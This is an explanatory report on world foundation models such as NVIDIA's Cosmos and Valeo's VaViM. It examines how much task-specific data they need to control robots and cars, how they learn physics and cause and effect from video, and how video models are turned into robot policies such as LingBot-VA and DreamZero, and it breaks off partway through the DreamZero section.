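# World foundation models as a shared base for robots and self-driving cars, and how much task-specific data they need

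## What is claimed for world foundation models, and how to count their data

A world model, now usually a large neural network, predicts how a scene will change from what a camera has seen and often an instruction or action. Given a picture of a mug near the edge of a table and the command to close a robot arm's gripper, it generates a few seconds of video in which the mug lifts or slips. Given the last few seconds of video from a car's front camera, it might show the cyclist ahead swinging out round a parked van. A world foundation model (WFM) is a world model pretrained on broad data at large scale, mostly video, so that other people can adapt it to many physical tasks, such as packing boxes with a robot arm or driving a car in Paris.

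Advocates of world foundation models say that they need far less specialised data to control a robot or drive a car than the usual kind of robot model does. To test that claim, we need to define some more terms.

A world model does not control a robot or car by itself; it needs a policy, the part of the system that turns observations and a goal into actions. A robot arm's policy outputs joint and gripper movements, and a car's outputs steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers usually get a policy from a pretrained model by post-training it. In this report, post-training and fine-tuning both mean any further training on a narrower domain, robot, vehicle or task. The data might be an afternoon of one arm folding towels, or a few hundred hours of driving from one make of car.

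Much of the data for this consists of demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a task that includes the actions taken, usually by a person at the controls. For example, someone guides the arm through the fold while a computer logs every joint angle, or drives round a roundabout while the car logs the wheel and pedals. Each log is specific to one embodiment, meaning a robot or vehicle body with its sensors and controls. A single arm with a two-finger gripper and a two-armed robot are different embodiments, as are a hatchback with one front camera and a van with six cameras. Joint angles from the single arm are of little use for the two-armed robot, which is a large part of why robot data is scarce while video is not.

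Two kinds of policy matter for the claim. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on images and text, then post-trained to output actions. The chipmaker NVIDIA makes VLAs for robots (the GR00T models, which its *What Is a World Action Model?* gives as an example) and for cars (Alpamayo). A world-action model (WAM) starts from a pretrained video or world model instead, and usually still predicts future observations alongside the actions. DreamZero, the robot policy in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), was built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes how the French car-parts supplier Valeo turned its driving-video model, VaViM, into a policy, VaVAM.

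A WFM is a base and a VLA is a finished policy, so the fair comparison for a VLA is a WAM. The distinction is not sharp, though, because NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as a VLA with a reasoning backbone from Cosmos, its own family of world foundation models.

The last term is the closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions change what it sees next. If the arm knocks the mug, it has to deal with the mug where it now lies. GENCI's *Autonomous Driving from Internet Videos via Generative Models* (2025), an article for France's national supercomputing agency, describes how researchers at Valeo's laboratory tested driving in a simulator that redraws a photorealistic street after every decision. Comparing the policy's outputs with a recording takes less computation but doesn't show how small errors accumulate. If the policy steers slightly wide, the next recorded frame still shows the car in its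 lane, although on a real road it would have drifted.

The idea of learning to act from a predictive model predates these systems. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a separate small network to predict each of two games, a racing game and a shooting game, and then trained a tiny controller on top of each network. The shooting game controller practised entirely inside the network's predictions and still worked in the real game. The current approach, in which one large pretraining run supports many smaller adaptations, arrived with Cosmos in January 2025. NVIDIA released pretrained Cosmos models for developers to fine-tune with their own videos, and early users included the robot makers 1X and Agility Robotics and the self-driving developers Uber and Waabi. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists version 3.5 of Cosmos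 in the company's portfolio.

### Who makes the claim

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* makes the claim about data most directly. It argues that pretraining on images and text teaches a model to describe a scene, but not what happens to a mug when a gripper closes on it. Post-training therefore has to teach a VLA the consequences of movements as well as the movements themselves. A video model already has a "physics prior", a set of expectations about how things fall, slide and fold, so post-training only has to specialise it. If that is right, a WAM needs "far less task-specific data" for a new arm or gripper, and it can benefit from varied recordings, whereas a VLA often needs near-identical demonstrations of one task.

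In *What Is a World Action Model?*, NVIDIA says that WAMs can take on entirely new tasks "without additional training", and calls this a fundamental advantage over VLAs. This goes further than saying that little data is needed. Both claims can be true if "without additional training" refers to new tasks on a robot the model has already been trained on, since NVIDIA also acknowledges that each new embodiment still requires its own post-training run.

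The other announcement came from the car industry on 22 January 2026, when Valeo and NATIX said they would build one of the largest open-source multi-camera WFMs (Valeo, 2026). NATIX is a Hamburg company that pays Tesla drivers in its own crypto token for footage from their cars. The companies promised to release the models, datasets and training tools so that developers could fine-tune the models for different regions and driving conditions. Valeo's earlier models had learned mainly from front cameras, and NATIX would add footage from all round the car. According to NATIX, the first version would start from 5,000 hours of multi-camera driving, with tens of thousands of hours to follow. NATIX also presents WFMs as the "underlying intelligence layer" for cars, robots, drones and augmented-reality systems.

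The announced data gives thin support to the claim of a shared base, since all 5,000 hours come from vehicles. NATIX stresses simulation, in which a WFM generates rare or dangerous scenes and developers train and test a driving policy on them. NATIX's *State of the Art*, a survey of the field, gives the same reason for wanting such models. This is hardly a claim that a model can be adapted with little task-specific data, since generating extra data is different from needing less of it.

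Searches up to early December 2026 found no release of the Valeo–NATIX model, though they may have missed one. NATIX's *Progress Update* (2026), from April, lists Valeo among clients and partners but mentions no model. In October Valeo began an open programme with a non-profit laboratory in Tübingen and Paris. The announcement by KE:SAI (2026) names VaVAM and another Valeo model, DrivoR, as earlier open work and doesn't mention NATIX. The new programme aims to build one compact model that can drive different vehicles with different sensors, which is the automotive version of the embodiment problem. For now, the 5,000 hours are part of a plan, and there are no results to judge.

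Neither Valeo nor NATIX seems to have compared WFMs with VLAs on how much data they need. Valeo's announcement doesn't mention VLAs. In *From VLMs to World Foundation Models*, NATIX's chief executive, Ghods, describes a pipeline in which a vision-language model finds rare events in archived footage, a WFM generates many variations of each, and a VLA learns to drive from the result. The claim that directly compares the two comes from NVIDIA and the research behind it. NVIDIA sells chips and NATIX sells footage, so both have a commercial interest here.

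### Three claims in one

"World foundation models need less data" runs together three statements that can come apart:

1. A small amount of data from the new task, robot or car is enough to adapt the model.
2. That amount is smaller than a VLA needs to reach the same performance.
3. One base model serves both robots and cars.

A WAM might learn a task from half an hour of demonstrations, but if a good VLA can do the same, the WAM has no data advantage. Or a WAM might need 500 hours where a VLA needs 1,000, which is a real saving but still a lot of data. Even if WAMs needed little data and less than VLAs, there might be no shared base, because robot and car developers could each have pretrained their own video model.

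The three claims also need different evidence. The claim that a small amount of task-specific data is enough requires a full count of the data the model had already learned from. The comparison with VLAs requires two policies with different backbones, trained on the same robot data and given the same closed-loop test. The claim of a shared base is the hardest to support. With the same target data, a shared base should do at least as well as a base trained for one field alone. Adapting one set of weights to both a robot arm and a car doesn't show this, because almost any large network will adapt to almost anything given enough new data.

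### Four layers of data

Ghods suggests that a pretrained model might learn quickly for the same reason a person learning to drive does. People already know before their first lesson what happens when two objects collide and why a pedestrian might hesitate at the kerb. The analogy is good, but it also shows the mistake in counting only task-specific data. A learner needs as few as forty hours at the wheel only because of seventeen years of earlier experience, and counting only the hours leaves out those years, just as counting only task-specific data leaves out the pretraining.

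For the models discussed here, the equivalent of those seventeen years comes in layers:

- General video is web-scale footage with no link to a particular robot or car: cooking clips, football, waves.
- Domain video shows the right kind of scene but has no action labels. For an arm it might be first-person footage of people's hands at work; for a car, dashcam recordings from the web.
- Action-labelled data consists of robot or driving recordings with the actions logged, across many tasks or many roads.
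- Target data covers the specific task, robot, car or place to which someone is adapting the model.

The humanoid-robot company 1X reports that it started with a 14-billion-parameter video generator, trained it on 900 hours of first-person human video, and then trained it on 70 hours of data from its robot, NEO. After the first 900 hours, the model had learned general object handling but still struggled to generate videos of NEO performing tasks. The 70 hours of NEO data adapted the model to the robot's appearance and way of moving. Citing only those 70 hours would be accurate but would leave out most of the training.

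In an invented example, three laboratories each teach a robot arm to load a dishwasher, and each reaches 80% success in the same closed-loop test.

| Data layer | Laboratory A (WAM) | Laboratory B (WAM) | Laboratory C (VLA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data | 1 million hours of web video | 1 million hours of web video | Images and text |
| Domain video | None | 500 hours of people in kitchens | None |
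| Action-labelled data | 2,000 hours from the same arm | None | None |
| Target data | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Laboratories A and B can both report using "30 minutes of data", but A's policy had already trained on 2,000 hours of moving the same arm. B's policy had to learn the arm's controls from those 30 minutes alone, which is far more impressive and far more useful to someone who owns a different arm. Both used a tenth of the target data that the VLA did, but A's saving might come entirely from the 2,000 hours, and the VLA could perhaps have matched it with the same recordings. Comparing B with C is closer to a test of video pretraining, since neither had action-labelled data beyond the target task.

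Advocates can fairly reply that if somebody else has already paid for the lower layers and given away the weights, a factory with one arm to train needs to count only its own 30 minutes of data. That holds as long as the action-labelled layer covers an arm like the factory's. If it doesn't, somebody may have to collect the 2,000 hours again, with a person at the controls for most of them.

An NVIDIA comparison suggests that this layer of action-labelled data improves policies. NVIDIA post-trained two policies for the same arm with the same recipe, data and computing power. One started from a base version of Cosmos 3 and succeeded 28.1% of the time on RoboLab, a robot benchmark. The other started from a version that had also trained on action data from several domains, and it succeeded 36.8% of the time. By NVIDIA's own description, the difference between the starting points was the earlier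 action training, so the gap seems to reflect the added action-labelled data more than the architecture, which NVIDIA credits. Both policies were WAMs, so the result is not evidence about VLAs.

### Hours, demonstrations and frames

Even with all four layers on the table, the figures often come in units that do not convert.

A driving dataset's size in hours depends on whether one counts driving time or video. Valeo gives NATIX's collection as over 100,000 hours of driving and as 600,000 hours of video. Both are right, since the ratio implies about six camera views for each hour on the road. At that ratio, the 5,000 hours planned as the new model's starting data would make 30,000 hours of video. VaViM used roughly 1,800 hours of mostly front-camera footage, so the new model would start with about three times as much data counted in driving hours, or about seventeen times as much counted in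 video hours. Six simultaneous views of the same empty motorway are worth much less as training data than footage of six different streets.

Demonstrations vary in length, so the number of them doesn't determine the hours of data. DROID, a widely used collection of robot-arm recordings, holds more than 50,000 demonstrations, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. That would be about 140 hours at ten seconds each, or more than 800 at a minute each. Similarly, 30 minutes of data could be sixty half-minute attempts at picking up a cup or ten three-minute attempts at loading a dishwasher. Sixty attempts show the policy sixty starting positions, and for a short task that variety may matter more than the total recording time.

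Frame counts are a worse measure of data because they depend on the number of cameras and the sampling rate. Half an hour of a robot arm's work, filmed by one camera at 30 frames a second, gives 54,000 frames. Three cameras give 162,000, while one camera sampled at five frames a second gives 9,000. The arm does the same work in each case, and most neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Reports of large pretraining sets mix units. For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA reports roughly 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. The action samples cover robot manipulation, driving, camera motion and first-person movement, but NVIDIA does not give clip lengths alongside these counts. Eight million samples would total about 4,400 hours at two seconds each, or about 44,000 hours at twenty seconds each. To compare them with a 30-minute dataset, one would need to know the length of the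 recordings, the number of cameras, and how many different tasks, places and bodies they cover.

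## What a model learns from predicting video

Advocates credit video models with a sense of cause and effect and of how people behave, in addition to the "physics prior". Engineers don't write any of this into the model, so if it is there, the model learned it by training to remove noise from video clips.

### From raw footage to training clips

NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how the company trained Cosmos-Predict2.5, a predecessor of Cosmos 3. NVIDIA started with 35 million hours of raw video from the open internet and proprietary collections. Software cut the footage at every change of shot, cropped black borders and discarded anything shorter than five seconds, which left more than 6 billion clips. Filters then removed clips that were ugly, distorted, covered in text or had unsuitable motion. NVIDIA also removed cartoons and video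 games, where objects may not fall as they do in reality. About 4% of the clips, or roughly 200 million, remained. Since each lasts between 5 and 60 seconds, they total between 280,000 and 3.3 million hours.

A vision-language model then captioned every five-second stretch, focusing on the main object and its motion. So a model pretrained on video also learns from a great deal of text, written by a model that was itself trained on images and text.

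The training data also includes specialized video. NVIDIA added 3.1 million surround-view driving clips of 20 seconds each (about 17,000 hours), recordings from several robot datasets, and footage chosen to show physical events such as glass shattering and balls colliding. In terms of the four layers, Cosmos-Predict2.5 had already trained on a good deal of domain video before anyone adapted it to a robot or car.

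### Removing the noise

The clips are still far too big to train on directly. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress and rebuild images, first turns each clip into latents, a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps most of the visible content. Cosmos-Predict2.5 uses the autoencoder from Wan 2.1, an open video generator from Alibaba. This autoencoder shrinks video fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width, so a clip of 93 frames, just under six seconds, becomes 24 latent frames. At the highest training resolution, this reduces the clip from 84 million pixels to about 84,000 patches, each a short list of numbers, which is few enough for a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to process together.

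The training method is called flow matching. It mixes the latents of a clip with random noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the clean clip in latent form, ε is an array of the same size filled with random numbers from a normal distribution, and t is a noise level between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the mixture xₜ is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t rises, the mixture moves in a straight line from clip to noise, and its velocity along that line is always ε − x. The network has to guess that velocity from the noisy mixture, and training adjusts it to make this quantity as small as possible:

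L(θ) = E ‖u(xₜ, t, c; θ) − (ε − x)‖²

The network's guess is u, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The conditioning, c, is whatever else the network receives, such as the caption and any frames without added noise. The squared double bars give the sum of squared differences between the guess and the right answer, and E means the average over clips, noise and noise levels. L is the resulting loss.

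If a latent value is 2, the noise value is −1 and t is 0.25, the network receives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25 and should predict a velocity of −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting t times this velocity from the input recovers the clean value, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the velocity, takes a small step back along it and repeats until t reaches 0. The autoencoder then turns the latents into frames.

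The model learns to predict by being conditioned on a video's opening frames. During most of the video training, NVIDIA left the first one or five frames clean and added noise to the rest. When the noise is heavy, the later frames are almost invisible, and the network has to infer what happens next from the opening frames and the caption. Light noise makes the task easier, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that they reveal much of what the noise hides. NVIDIA therefore weighted training towards heavy noise, and after abrupt jumps appeared in the generated videos, it drew an extra 5% of the samples from the noisiest 2% of the range.

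The main alternative is next-token prediction, which Valeo's VaViM uses. This method turns video into codes from a fixed list and trains the network to predict each code from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next word. It generates a video one code at a time, whereas flow matching refines all parts of a clip together.

A model can learn physics from video even if its loss has no term for physical laws such as gravity. Squared error is smallest when the model's prediction equals the average correct answer over all the clips that fit its input. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when the input determines the future, the best possible prediction follows the dynamics of the training videos. This result describes an ideal network, and experiments are needed to show how close real networks come.

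### The two transformers of Cosmos 3

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model made of two transformers joined at every layer. The reasoner takes in text and images and produces text word by word. The generator removes noise from video, sound and actions. Each has its own weights, but the generator can use the reasoner's internal results. The reasoner does not use the generator's. NVIDIA kept the reasoner frozen while pretraining the generator, so that learning to make video would not damage the reasoner's ability to interpret text and images.

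Both halves of each released model started as copies of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Cosmos3-Nano started as two copies of the 8-billion-parameter version, for a total of 16 billion parameters, and Cosmos3-Super as two copies of the 32-billion version, for a total of 64 billion. A policy built on Cosmos 3 therefore inherits pretraining on images and text as well as video, so if it beats a VLA, the video may not be the reason.

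NVIDIA reduced 7.8 billion raw images and 3 billion raw videos to the 767 million images and 348 million video clips in the pretraining set. It added the 8 million action samples later, in a stage it calls mid-training, along with 75 million selected clips of robots, driving, human activity and simulated physics. NVIDIA puts the action data at 61,300 hours, or about 26 seconds a sample.

| Action data in Cosmos 3 | Hours | What the model receives as the action |
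|---|---|---|
| First-person hand work | 41,300 | Movement of the head and wrists, position of the fingertips |
| Driving | 10,000 | Movement of the car, as seen from its front camera |
| Robots | 5,400 | Movement of the arm, opening of the gripper |
| Moving cameras | 4,600 | Camera movement, estimated from ordinary video |

Two-thirds of this footage shows people's hands. Of the robot hours, about 4,400 come from AgiBot machines, 442 from the Franka Panda arm (used in the DROID dataset) and 35 from UR arms. The owner of a UR arm therefore has much less to build on than the owner of a Franka, unless what the model learned from human hands and other robots carries over.

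### Physics

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the training objective itself on a lamp hanging from a ceiling in an earthquake. They trained six open video models, including Cosmos3-Nano, each on 5,206 rendered clips of swinging lamps, about 17 hours in all. Given the ceiling's movement as input, each model had to generate 12 seconds of the lamp's response. The loss was ordinary flow matching, with no term for physics. The scene was simple enough that the researchers could measure the lamp's position in millimetres and check whether it obeyed particular physical laws.

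All six models reproduced resonance: the lamp swung most when the shaking matched its natural rhythm, and the size of the effect was within 6% of the true value. Five of the six kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod allows. The same five also captured something subtler, which is that wide swings take longer than narrow ones. The period is roughly

T ≈ Tₙ(1 + θ₀²/16)

where Tₙ is the period of a very small swing and θ₀ is the widest angle, in radians. Widening the swing from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by about 7%. These nonlinear effects made up only 0.74% of the squared motion in the training clips, so the models had picked up a law from a very faint trace of it.

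The models could not always apply the law they had learned. When the researchers gave them only a still image of the lamp released at 60°, Wan 2.2 made it swing properly in three of four runs, but HunyuanVideo-1.5 left it hanging motionless in mid-air. Given two seconds of earlier motion ending in exactly the same position, HunyuanVideo-1.5 made the lamp swing at once and with the right kind of timing, which shows that it had learned the law but could not infer the lamp's state from one image.

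It is harder to tell how much of this came from pretraining. Before the 17 hours of training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, but this was a harsh test because the numerical description of the shaking had no effect until training began. Showing that pretraining helped would require training the same networks from random weights on the same clips and finding that they did worse. The study is good evidence that models can learn physics by predicting video, but weaker evidence that they had already learned it from web video. In an extension with a rocking block, Li and colleagues also found that the models learned sustained motion better than brief impacts. This is a concern for robots, because much of what matters when a gripper picks something up happens at the moment of contact.

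Benchmarks test the models without such narrow training. Physics-IQ contains videos of 66 real experiments, such as a ball knocking over dominoes, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model is given the start of a video and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amount, and on how closely the pixels match the real video. Two runs of the same experiment differ slightly, so the similarity between their videos sets the maximum score.

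In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited this benchmark and found unclear or wrong prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59. They corrected both problems and changed the scoring so that a second real take would get 100, then tested six models on predicting video from a single starting image. With the improved prompts, Grok Imagine Video scored highest, at 34.8, and Cosmos3-Nano scored 29.1.

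NVIDIA reports 40.2 for the same Cosmos model on the original benchmark, where Rädsch and colleagues got 21.7 with the original prompts and 27.8 with their own. NVIDIA rewrote the prompts with a separate procedure, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Sora 2's score rose from 12.7 to 25.3 when better prompts stopped the camera from wandering. So a fair part of a Physics-IQ score has little to do with physics, and differences of a few points between models mean almost nothing.

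In NVIDIA's tests, Cosmos3-Super scored 43.8 when given one image and 59.7 when given three seconds of video. This fits the hanging lamp example, because a still frame does not show how fast anything is moving, and a model that has learned the physical law still needs the speed to predict the motion.

A newer benchmark, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses no reference videos. Its 40 tasks, in areas from collisions and optics to melting and magnetism, test relations that software can measure in the video itself. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed, and a wheel that rolls without slipping should move forward at its turning speed times its radius. Eight models, including Cosmos3-Super, generated 1,280 videos for the test, and the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. The score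 includes a small allowance for visual consistency, and a video too incoherent to pass a first check gets no credit for physics, so the score isn't the percentage of videos with correct physics.

These results rule out the strong reading of the physics prior, in which a pretrained model accurately predicts how objects behave. Partly correct physics may still be a much better start than none, though, because a policy does not need to predict how fast water drains from a tank in order to fold a towel.

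### Cause and effect

Video shows which events tend to follow others. For example, drivers approaching a zebra crossing mostly hold their speed when nobody is about to step out and slow down when somebody is. A model trained on such footage could learn to associate holding speed with an empty crossing. If it is then used to predict what happens when the car holds its speed, it might make the dangerous mistake of generating an empty crossing even if somebody is about to step out.

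Put formally, a model trained on video alone learns the left-hand side of this equation:

p(future | scene) = Σ p(future | scene, action) × p(action | scene)

Each p is a probability conditional on what follows the bar, and the sum runs over all the actions the driver or robot might take. The last term describes what people usually do. The term before it describes what each action would lead to, which is what a controller needs. Many different combinations of these two terms give the same left-hand side, so more footage of the same kind doesn't show which combination is correct.

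A model can learn some of the effects of actions from passive video. For example, a video of a hand pushing a mug off a table shows what a push does. But passive video doesn't connect the push to a robot's own controls, and it lacks examples of actions that people rarely take. NVIDIA gives much the same reason for adding action data to Cosmos 3, and devotes a quarter of mid-training to it. NVIDIA trains the model to predict the video from the actions, work out the actions from the video (inverse dynamics), and generate both together.

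Even with action labels, a recording isn't an experiment, because the drivers who held their speed did so for a reason. The model can take that reason into account if the cameras show everything the driver reacted to, but not if the driver heard a siren or caught a glance from somebody out of shot. Recordings of mistakes help, since they show actions that a sensible operator would have avoided, and NVIDIA kept failed robot attempts in the data for this purpose. The labels are also limited because Cosmos 3 mostly derives its actions from how the body moved, not from the command it received. An arm straining against a jammed drawer therefore gets nearly the same label as an arm at rest beside it.

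The hanging-lamp experiment directly tested intervention. Halfway through 24 unseen cases, the researchers halved the shaking, replaced it with another pattern or stopped it. Wan 2.2 accurately followed 60 of the 63 altered versions, four other models followed between 53 and 63, and the weakest, SANA-Video 2.0, followed 27. The frames before the change were the same in each version, so the models must have been responding to the changed input.

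Pretrained models do far worse when the change is in the scene and they have not been trained on the task. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on 50 simulated chain reactions, such as a ball that tips a plank that starts a row of dominoes. The models were given the first frame and a description and made a video of what followed. The researchers then scored how closely the movement in each video matched the simulation, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.194 for movement in the right place, and 0.043 when the movement also had to come at the right time. Cosmos3-Nano did best on questions about which events took place, with 0.357, but its score for movement in the right place at the right time was only average.

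The researchers then deleted, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and asked the models to generate the scene again. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though the change should have had large effects. In others, the models changed motion that should have stayed the same, and the best scores for preserving it were only about 0.25 to 0.30.

The timing measure is strict. A row of dominoes that falls correctly but half a second late scores badly, and errors build up along a chain. But even when the prompt described the entire chain of events, the average timing score rose only to 0.067, and allowing the timing to stretch brought that to 0.104. Most of these models lose track of the objects before cause and effect becomes relevant. In 90 videos that the researchers examined closely, 84% of the first failures were basic ones, where an object changed or vanished or an expected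 event never happened.

The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because one set of models had trained on the same system it was tested on. Still, their results are consistent with NVIDIA's argument for action data. Video models can learn to respond correctly to a cause when they receive it as an input during training, but they do not seem to learn this reliably from video alone. If so, part of what a robot needs has to come from the expensive, action-labelled layer of data.

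### Human behaviour

A lamp's future follows from its position, its speed and the movement of the ceiling, but a pedestrian at the kerb may cross or wait, and the picture doesn't determine which. Flow matching can represent this uncertainty because different starting noise leads to different videos. A single convincing clip of somebody crossing is of little use to a driving policy, because it doesn't show how likely crossing is. The proper test would be whether each outcome appears in the generated videos about as often as it does in reality. If one pedestrian in five steps out in a certain kind of situation, about one generated video in five should show it.

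Searches up to early December 2026 found no such test of a world foundation model for pedestrians or other drivers. The closest evidence on driving in NVIDIA's report comes from two tests of recognising events that have already happened. The reasoner half of Cosmos3-Super sorted videos into collisions, near misses and uneventful driving with 79% accuracy. It also identified behaviour at stop signs with 82% accuracy, on a set of only 50 videos.

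Human World Bench measures how well models generate video of people working with their hands. Each model gets a first-person image and an instruction for one of 180 manual tasks, and people judge whether the video shows the right actions and whether the hands and objects behave plausibly. Cosmos3-Super scored 71.9 out of 100, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 67.8 and Wan 2.2 at 60.7. The larger version of the earlier Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 38.7. Cosmos 3 trained on 41,300 hours of hand recordings, which may explain some of the improvement, although Wan's score shows that a general video generator can come fairly close.

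The instruction specifies what the person will do, so the benchmark measures how well the model can show a known action being carried out. That ability is useful for a robot that has to imitate the action. A self-driving car has to predict which action a person will take, and the claim that these models understand people has not been tested on that kind of prediction.

### When the better-looking video is the worse prediction

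For the hanging lamp, Li and colleagues scored appearance with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate how different two images look. Lower scores mean a closer match. Cosmos3-Nano had the best appearance score of the six models, 0.0187 against 0.0262 for Wan 2.2. But Wan tracked the lamp's sideways movement more accurately, with an average error of 18.7 millimetres against 24.9 for Cosmos. The difference is less than a third of a pixel, too small to see in the video.

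The lamp that hung in mid-air is a more serious failure, and the usual measures did not detect it either. HunyuanVideo-1.5 also scored higher than Wan on appearance and came second on movement. A standard set of eight video-quality measures showed no meaningful decline after its training, even though most of its videos that had previously shown movement were now still.

Larger tests show the same split between plausibility and accuracy. In NVIDIA's human evaluation, people answered yes-or-no questions about whether generated videos matched the prompt and looked physically and visually right. Cosmos3-Super scored 89.6 when it started from an image, close to the 94.4 for real footage. On Physics-IQ, where the video has to match what really happened, the same model scored 43.8 when starting from an image. The two tests use different scenes and scoring scales, but a model can evidently generate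 video that looks almost as plausible as real footage and is still far from accurate.

*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores objects and physics separately in the same videos. Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. A language model judged the videos, and Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 answers only 64.6% of such physics questions correctly, against 88.4% of questions about objects, so the automatic judging is less reliable for physics.

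Training can also favour how a video looks over whether it is physically accurate. In the last stage of training Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to raise scores from an automatic judge of visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. People preferred the resulting videos, but none of the three scores measures whether the events shown would really happen. Anyone choosing a video backbone for a robot would do better to compare models on measured accuracy of motion than on viewers' votes.

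## Turning a video model into a robot controller, and why that might save data

A video model outputs pictures, which can't directly control a robot that takes numbers as commands. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA, a policy that uses fifteen numbers for each arm at each moment: seven for the position and orientation of the hand, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. Web video doesn't include these numbers, so engineers have to connect the policy's pretrained video model, called the video backbone, to the robot's controls.

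A video model can be turned into a robot controller in three main ways. It can generate a video of the future and then infer the actions that would produce it. It can generate the video and the actions together. Or it can learn from video prediction during training and output only actions once the robot is running. In every case the policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that often covers a second or two.

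### Generating a future, then inferring the actions

UniPi, the system in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), treated robot control as video generation. A video generator turned a written instruction into a clip of the robot doing the task. A small, separately trained inverse dynamics network then predicted the action that leads from each frame to the next. The generator could learn from video without action labels, and the small network needed no information about the task.

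In its experiments, UniPi ran open-loop, meaning it planned once and carried out the plan without checking the camera again. If the gripper missed a cup, the arm would still go through the pouring motion.

LingBot-VA runs closed-loop. It takes in camera images, an instruction and the actions the robot has taken so far, and works in two steps:

1. Predict the next few video frames from the earlier frames and actions.
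2. Infer the next actions from the predicted frames, the earlier frames and the earlier actions.

The second step uses the history because two neighbouring frames may not show everything it needs, such as whether the gripper already holds something. The policy predicts four actions for each video frame because a robot's commands change faster than the picture does. It usually predicts four frames and sixteen actions at a time. The robot carries out the actions, and the policy adds the real camera images to its memory before predicting again.

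The video part of LingBot-VA began as a 5-billion-parameter version of the Wan 2.2 generator. The action part is a narrower transformer with about 350 million parameters. It can work from an unfinished video because a blurred frame can still show where the arm is going. Li and colleagues trained it with noise added to the video 50% of the time. At run time, the model takes three denoising steps and stops at a noise level of 0.4, where 0 is a clean video.

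This design's weakness is that the actions depend on a predicted video that may be wrong. The problem gets worse when the robot keeps moving while the model computes, because the model then has to plan from a moment that the cameras haven't recorded yet. A simple version of LingBot-VA filled this gap with its own earlier forecast, and the new video it generated tended to continue that forecast smoothly even where the latest camera images contradicted it. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, this version succeeded 74.3% of the time, but only 32.9% of the time on tasks with three steps.

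Li and colleagues improved this by having the model start from the latest real image, predict the result of the actions already under way, and plan from there. Success rose to 90.4% overall and 85.6% on the three-step tasks. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes the system's successor, which also bases each new prediction on the latest real observation.

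### Predicting video and actions together

DreamZero generates video and actions in one process. Its inputs are the current and recent camera images, an instruction, and the robot's joint positions. If the robot has several cameras, their views are placed side by side in a single image, so the video backbone needs no redesign. The outputs are the next 1.6 seconds of video and the corresponding actions. For the two-armed AgiBot robot, that is 48 actions at 30 per second.

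NVIDIA added only a few small networks to the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 backbone. Some turn joint readings and actions into tokens, the lists of numbers that a transformer processes, and another turns the transformer's output back into actions. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026), which restates the design formally, gives each action as 32 numbers and its token as 5,120 numbers. Training updates the whole transformer and the new networks, but not the autoencoder or the text and image encoders.

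*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* justifies the design by splitting the joint prediction into two parts:

p(video, actions | past, instruction, joints) = p(video | past, instruction, joints) × p(actions | video, past, joints)

The first term on the right is video prediction, and the second is inverse dynamics. The equation applies the rule that the chance of two things together is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. Its only assumption is that the second term can leave out the instruction, so the video has to contain everything in the instruction that matters for the actions. This is reasonable for "put the cup on the shelf" but less so for "press firmly", because a firm press and a light one can look the same.

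The equation describes what DreamZero has to learn. At run time the network doesn't compute one term and then the other, as LingBot-VA does. It removes noise from both outputs at once. Let z be the clean video latents for one chunk, a the actions, and ε and η random noise of matching sizes. In the notation used earlier for flow matching (the paper runs t in the opposite direction), the network receives

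zₜ = (1 − t)z + tε  and  aₜ = (1 − t)a + tη

and training minimises

L(θ) = E w(t) [ ‖uᵛ − (ε − z)‖² + ‖uᵃ − (η − a)‖² ]

Here uᵛ and uᵃ are the network's predictions of the video and action velocities, and the weight w(t) can make some noise levels count more than others. Both predictions depend on the noisy video, the noisy actions, the noise level and the conditioning, which consists of the instruction, the joint readings and the earlier chunks. The network can therefore use the partly denoised video to improve its actions, and the partly denoised actions to improve the video. Video and actions share t, so the network denoises them together.

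A training sequence has up to four chunks and lasts about six and a half seconds. When the network learns to denoise the third chunk, it receives the real first and second chunks as context. NVIDIA reproduces this situation on the robot with the following loop:

1. Encode the latest camera images and keep the results in memory.
2. Start from random noise and denoise one chunk of video and actions.
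3. Send the actions to the robot.
4. Discard the generated video, and put the frames that the cameras actually recorded into memory in its place.

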